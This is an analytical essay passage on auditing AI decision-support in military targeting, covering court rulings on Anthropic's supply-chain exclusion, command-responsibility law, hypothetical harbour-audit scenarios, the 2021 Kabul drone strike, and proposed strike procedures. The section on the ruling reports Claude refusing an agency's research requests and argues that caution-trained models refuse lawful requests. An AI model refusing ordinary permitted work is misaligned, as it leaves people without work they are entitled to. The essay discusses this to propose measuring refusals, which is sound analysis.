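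The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had interpreted differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked with it on a solution. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because of national security. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires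 malicious intent.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under the first law, but the Pentagon may use the second to remove Anthropic from its contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he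 wrote on 20 November.

### What the dispute means for audits

Neither court decided whether a supplier should be able to audit how a military uses its model, but the appeals ruling may affect what suppliers are willing to build into their products. Seventeen former national security officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a supply chain risk designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises a similar worry about any supplier that is merely able to manipulate its product.

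These warnings go somewhat further than the ruling. The majority was concerned about Claude refusing tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. No "lawful use" clause covers planning an attack on a hospital full of patients, because that is unlawful. But a model often cannot tell whether a request is lawful, so training it to be cautious will also make it refuse some lawful requests. The ruling gives suppliers a reason to train out refusals of both lawful and unlawful requests.

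Auditors could reduce the conflict by measuring refusals. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but refusals are much easier to count than wrongly identified buildings because nobody has to visit a site to check them. As with rare faults in a target list, testers would need about 3,000 lawful requests to be fairly sure of seeing a refusal that occurs once in 1,000. They could repeat the test for every new version. It could not rule out refusals in situations nobody had imagined, but the Pentagon would know roughly how often the model refused the kinds of request tested.

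Checking how the model is used requires a different kind of audit. An auditor with security clearance who works for neither the company nor the Pentagon could read a random sample of prompts each month, compare them with the contract and the law, and report the number of breaches to both parties and a congressional committee. The company would not see operational secrets, and officers would not have to ask it for permission. The auditor would probably miss a single abusive request among millions, but would have a good chance of finding a practice that had become routine. The Pentagon would have to agree to the arrangement, and it has less reason to do so while it can exclude a supplier that insists on it.

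## How audit findings reach commanders and who answers for them

An auditor who counts breaches usually has no power to stop them. If auditors in the invented city find that officers approve harbour targets without opening the images, the finding protects people only once it reaches someone who can change what the officers do. That person is more likely to act if a ministry, a parliament or a criminal court can later demand an explanation.

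### Owing an account and being to blame

Blanchard and colleagues, following Novelli and colleagues, distinguish accountability from moral responsibility. People are accountable if they must inform an authority about their conduct and justify it. Moral responsibility depends on a person's own agency, including what they knew and could have done. A commander who took over the city headquarters yesterday can owe the ministry an account of last month's strikes without deserving any blame for them. An officer who approved the bakery unread in order to leave early deserves blame even if nobody ever asks about it. Better scrutiny can therefore ensure that there is always somebody to question, but the ministry may still find that nobody was morally to blame for a particular strike.

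A person is accountable in this way only if they recognise the authority, the authority can question them, and their power is limited. A headquarters that answers auditors only when it suits the staff is not accountable to them.

Novelli and colleagues list seven features of an accountability regime. The last column applies them to the invented city.

| Feature | Question | In the invented city |
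|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the account for? | Keeping wrong recommendations from leading to attacks |
| Range | What is it about? | Harbour recommendations and how officers check them |
| Agent | Who owes it? | The commander, for use; the head of the programme office, for the software |
| Forum | Who receives it? | An inspector general who reports to a parliamentary committee |
| Standard | What do they judge it by? | The law of armed conflict; 98 of 100 recommendations correct in every district |
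| Process | How do they obtain it? | A monthly sample and a written reply within 14 days |
| Implications | What follows? | Suspension in the district; discipline for ignoring a finding |

Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals of accountability: compliance (binding people to a standard), report (recording their conduct so that others can challenge it), oversight (examining the evidence) and enforcement (deciding the consequences). An audit can serve the first three, but an auditor rarely has the authority to enforce anything. Blanchard and colleagues advise defence organisations to build on the accountability structures they already have. The main one is the chain of command, to which international law attaches criminal liability.

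### What the law requires of a commander

Commanders who order a crime are directly liable for it. Command responsibility is a separate form of liability, for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. According to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, this liability depends on the commander's relationship with the subordinate, knowledge of the crime and failure to act.

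A superior is someone with effective control over a subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's conduct. Formal rank does not decide this. If an intelligence officer belongs to a separate agency but takes orders from a commander every day, the commander may still count as the officer's superior. Political leaders and civilian managers can also be superiors.

Treaties differ on what superiors must have known to be liable. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977), superiors may be liable if they knew of a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing one or was going to. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who "should have known" of the crimes. It sets a higher bar for civilian superiors, who must have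 known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

The ICRC treats the military versions of the knowledge test as forms of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to people who had the means to find out. Their wording differs, though, because the protocol's test starts from information the commander had, whereas the Rome Statute's could cover a commander who never received the information but should have. The ICRC adds that a superior who fails to keep informed can also be held responsible.

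Under command responsibility, commanders answer only for failing to take measures within their power. Article 87 of the protocol requires them to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The Rome Statute requires them to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. Command responsibility is therefore not strict liability, and a commander who took every reasonable step is not guilty if a subordinate still commits a crime. But prosecutors need not prove that the inaction directly caused the crime, according to the ICRC's summary of the tribunals' case law.

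The United States is a party to neither treaty, but the ICRC counts a similar rule as customary law in both international and civil wars.

### An adverse audit as notice

Audits may have a legal effect because legal responsibility can depend on what a person knew. Suppose auditors check 150 of the city system's harbour recommendations and find 45 wrong. The logs show that officers approved 36 of the 45 without opening an image. The commander receives the report on 1 June. On 20 June an officer approves another harbour target without opening an image, and a missile destroys a fish cold store, killing the night staff.

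In May the commander could truthfully have said that nobody had reported a problem. By 20 June the commander had information about what the officers were doing and could have ordered them to open the images. If the officer's conduct was a crime, the commander may now be culpable for not acting. The ICRC factsheet does not discuss audits, so this argument rests on the treaties' wording, which a court could read more narrowly.

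The argument works best when a finding describes what people did. Software cannot be a subordinate who commits a crime, so a finding that the model is 70 per cent accurate around the harbour is not in itself information about a breach. It becomes much more serious when combined with the log of unread approvals. If officers approve ten harbour recommendations without reading them, the chance that all ten targets are military is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent. A commander who has both facts can be almost certain that civilian objects are reaching the target list, though not which ones.

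A commander who orders an attack also has a personal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Whether the checks were adequate depends on what the commander knew, and after 1 June the commander knew from the report that harbour recommendations were wrong three times in ten. Approving one without any other evidence would be hard to defend, even if every subordinate had behaved properly. In many cases this duty will matter more than command responsibility, which applies only when someone else has committed a crime.

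### When a report does not give notice

Some reports never reach the commander. If the programme office files this one under "software improvements", the office knows about the fault but does not control the officers, and the commander who does control them is unaware of it. Under the protocol, the commander may escape liability because the information never reached headquarters. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors could ask why a commander who relied on the system every day never requested its audit results. They would have a stronger case if the commander had told staff not to forward such reports. A dated receipt in the audit trail would show when the commander received a report, but not whether the commander read it. A warning can also get lost without anyone hiding it, as the analyst's remark about the school in Minab did.

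Other reports reach commanders but are too vague to use. "Performance may vary in complex urban environments" would be true of any targeting system, and a commander could not tell from it what to change. "Officers approved 36 of 45 wrong harbour targets without opening an image" identifies the place and the conduct, so the obvious response is to order officers to open the images. To give a commander notice, auditors should state where the fault occurs, how often, what people are doing about it and which measure would reduce the harm immediately.

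Finally, many errors are not crimes. The Rome Statute's offence of attacking civilian objects requires intent, so an officer who honestly mistook the cold store for a depot has probably not committed it. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness meets this requirement, which matters for officers who have been warned but still approve targets without reviewing them. Without an underlying crime, a commander cannot incur criminal command responsibility, however clear the audit was.

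The protocol still covers some of these cases. Article 86 refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for breaches, and failing to verify a target breaches the protocol even when it is not a war crime. An armed force could therefore reprimand or remove a commander who ignored the harbour report. The state also remains responsible under Article 91 for what its forces do, and may owe compensation.

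When audit reports count as notice, a commander who fears liability may prefer not to receive them, and staff may soften the wording or deliver findings orally. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test weakens this incentive but does not remove it. A fixed distribution list works better, because the auditor sends every finding to the same people on the same day without anyone having to ask.

### Following the harbour finding

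The auditor sends the harbour report to the programme office, the legal adviser and the commander on 1 June, and each of them can do something that the others cannot.

| Who | What they learn or work out | What they can do that day | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 45 of 150 recommendations were wrong, and officers approved 36 of those unread | Inform everyone at once | Switch off the system |
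| Programme office | The software mistakes night deliveries to cold stores for military supply runs | Switch off harbour recommendations or raise the threshold | Order officers to open the images |
| Legal adviser | A harbour recommendation alone does not verify a target | Advise against attacks that rest only on one | Overrule the commander |
| Commander | All of this, if the others pass it on | Forbid use in the harbour, order a second check, discipline officers | Repair the software or stop other headquarters using it |

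The commander and the programme office could each stop the harm on the first day, so each can easily leave it to the other. Suppose the programme office starts a 30-day retraining of the model and assumes that the commander has warned the officers. The commander hears that a fix is on the way and changes nothing. The legal adviser has read the audit report but reviews individual target files, which do not show whether a harbour target rests only on the software's recommendation. The system still recommends ten harbour targets a day, three of them wrong, and officers still approve four in five of the wrong ones. After 30 days, 72 more civilian objects have reached the commander as approved targets.

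Afterwards, the commander would have the most to answer for, because the commander had the report and controlled the officers. The head of the programme office could face discipline for leaving the recommendations switched on, but probably has no command responsibility, because the office does not control the people who approve targets. The legal adviser's position depends on whether, after reading the report, they warned the commander against relying on harbour recommendations. If a neighbouring headquarters used the same software but received no copy of the report, its commander would have had no notice.

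An owner can prevent this drift by making suspension the default. If an audit result falls below the pass mark, harbour recommendations would stop automatically, and the commander could restart them only by signing a statement that gives the reason and names the extra checks. The signature would also prove that the commander knew about the finding. Without such a rule the finding is only advice, since none of the national rules described earlier gives an outside auditor the power to stop a system.

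The rule would also block the 70 per cent of harbour recommendations that are correct, and some of those targets may be urgent. But analysts could still find and verify harbour targets by other means, as they did before the system arrived.

### The Kabul strike

An investigation into a US drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 found errors but led to no announced punishment. Analysts had watched a car for eight hours and judged it an imminent threat to the airport, where US forces were evacuating people and a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans on 26 August. The drone fired a missile at the car, killing three men and seven children. Human Rights Watch (2021) identifies the targeted man as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based aid group.

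The Pentagon's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the mistake mainly to how people interpreted intelligence and the car's movements, and it does not mention targeting software. The case still shows what an armed force does with an adverse finding.

General Kenneth McKenzie, head of Central Command, ordered the first investigation of the Kabul drone strike and presented its findings at a Pentagon briefing in September. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered an independent investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. It found execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator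 finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing an "aggregate process breakdown" and reports that he found no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence.

Said's classified report went to the chain of command, which was to consider accountability. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, who led Special Operations Command, for recommendations. On 13 December the Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that both had recommended changes to procedures, which Austin had approved. Kirby confirmed that neither had recommended punishment for anyone. He did not expect any "personal accountability" for the strike, but he referred a question about discipline by lower-ranking commanders to the two generals.

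The public accounts of that decision differ on whether the commanders took a position on punishment. The New York Times, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, reported that they had "found no grounds" for penalising anyone. Kirby said their recommendations contained no line for or against accountability. If he was right, the generals did not explain in their recommendations why nobody should be punished, although Kirby insisted that the department had considered the question seriously.

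There is a reasonable case for the outcome. The people involved believed they were stopping an attack, and they were working in the aftermath of a mass killing. Investigators need witnesses to speak openly, and witnesses may be less open if honest mistakes end careers. Several small failures can also add up to a disaster. If a warning has to pass through five people, and each handles it correctly nine times in ten, it gets through only 59 per cent of the time, though none of the five is especially careless.

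But people design a process, and commanders decide whether it is good enough to use. Kirby ruled out poor leadership along with negligence, yet Said's team recommended safeguards against confirmation bias and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike. Investigators could have asked who was responsible for those procedures before this strike. The accountability review was also weak because McKenzie, whose command was responsible for the strike, was one of the two officers Austin asked to conduct it. Human Rights Watch criticised the outcome as part of a longer record of failures to respond to civilian harm.

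Much of the evidence stayed secret. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of a Central Command investigation. Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that newly released documents showed the command was aware of possible civilian casualties on the day of the strike. That falls short of knowing that the target was wrong, but an outside forum would have wanted to ask about it in 2021.

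The investigation still had some effect. In November 2021 Austin said the department might change its policies on holding leaders accountable for errant strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin to Review Strike Policies After Civilian Deaths*. Two months later he ordered the plan to reduce civilian harm, which the department has since largely stopped carrying out. Commanders who received Said's findings and later ran urgent strikes without any safeguard against confirmation bias could also hardly argue that they didn't know the risk.

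### Audits as cover

One objection to auditing is that it can protect the institution more than the people at risk. Blanchard and colleagues warn of "ethics bluewashing", in which an organisation makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is. They also describe "ethics shirking", in which nobody has established who is accountable and the harm falls on people further down the line. A ministry might publish that its targeting system "passed an independent ethics audit" when the auditors saw only test images, and officials could cite the audit in their defence after a wrongful strike.

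The danger is real, and a favourable result can even make conduct worse, as the sample check of Lavender reportedly did.

Passing an audit gives officers less legal protection than they may hope. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report on decision-support systems, says that individuals and their commanders remain responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program. It adds that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. The same reasoning applies to an audit certificate, because a system that was right about 98 of 100 buildings last month may be wrong about the one on the screen now.

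If audits were abolished, officials could still claim that the system was reliable, and critics would have less evidence to use against them. A practical test of an audit is whether a failing result would have had consequences. An owner who set a pass mark beforehand and agreed to suspend the system if it scored lower took a risk by commissioning the audit. If the owner can withhold a bad result and publish a good one, the audit serves mostly to promote the system.

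### Blame for the last person to approve

Another objection is that audits may direct blame at the wrong person. The log shows who pressed the approval button and when, but the decision to set a daily quota may be recorded only in meeting minutes. An auditor who starts from the log will therefore find the junior officer who pressed the button before finding whoever set the quota.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a recommendation from a partner country's model with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's analysts, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The article argues that Australian commanders must take responsibility for recommendations they did not produce or review and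 "cannot fully audit". Published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for judging these recommendations, so the commander has to ask whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies.

The article calls this burden command responsibility, but it uses the term loosely. The partner's analysts are not under the Australian commander's effective control, and a model is not a subordinate. The commander answers for the decision to attack, not for the whole system. The article stresses that the commander can still say no.

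A commander can meaningfully refuse a bad recommendation only if they have some way to recognise it. The ICRC observes that users may be willing but unable to engage with a complex system's output, and it wants armed forces to preserve time for deliberation. Investigators should therefore find out who set the 90-second limit. If a missile launcher is about to fire, the enemy set the deadline, and a quick decision may be the best one feasible. If headquarters wanted more strikes per shift, the officer who set that pace bears more responsibility than the one who struggled to keep up.

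The Cove's article proposes five procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A flag would mark targets whose training data were suspect or whose model had recently changed. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask five set questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. After the strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence and the checks people made.

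These five procedures would be better than one invented at 02:47, but they are weaker safeguards than they appear. The script allows 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds for each question and its answer, so it can only confirm checks that somebody has already made. If nobody has independent evidence, the commander should refuse. The flag for suspect data does not stop the strike, and none of the procedures names anyone who can suspend the system. The article also calls for a new legal review when a model changes in service, which would help if Defence adopted it.

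Nobody can audit a model in 90 seconds, and commanders should not have to, because auditors can do that work weeks earlier. The commander needs only the findings that bear on the target, such as "this model was wrong about three in ten harbour buildings in May". Reading that aloud takes about as long as reading out the confidence score and is more informative. If the model belongs to a partner, the Australian force would have to make access to the audit results a condition of use, because a commander cannot request them during the strike.

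Commanders who see audit findings on screen would be more answerable, since they could not claim ignorance of them. The findings would also help show when the fault lay higher up. The unit's record of each strike could list everyone who had received earlier adverse findings about the model. If a general and a programme office had known about the harbour errors since 1 June and kept the system running, investigators would have reason to question them before the officer who had 90 seconds to decide.
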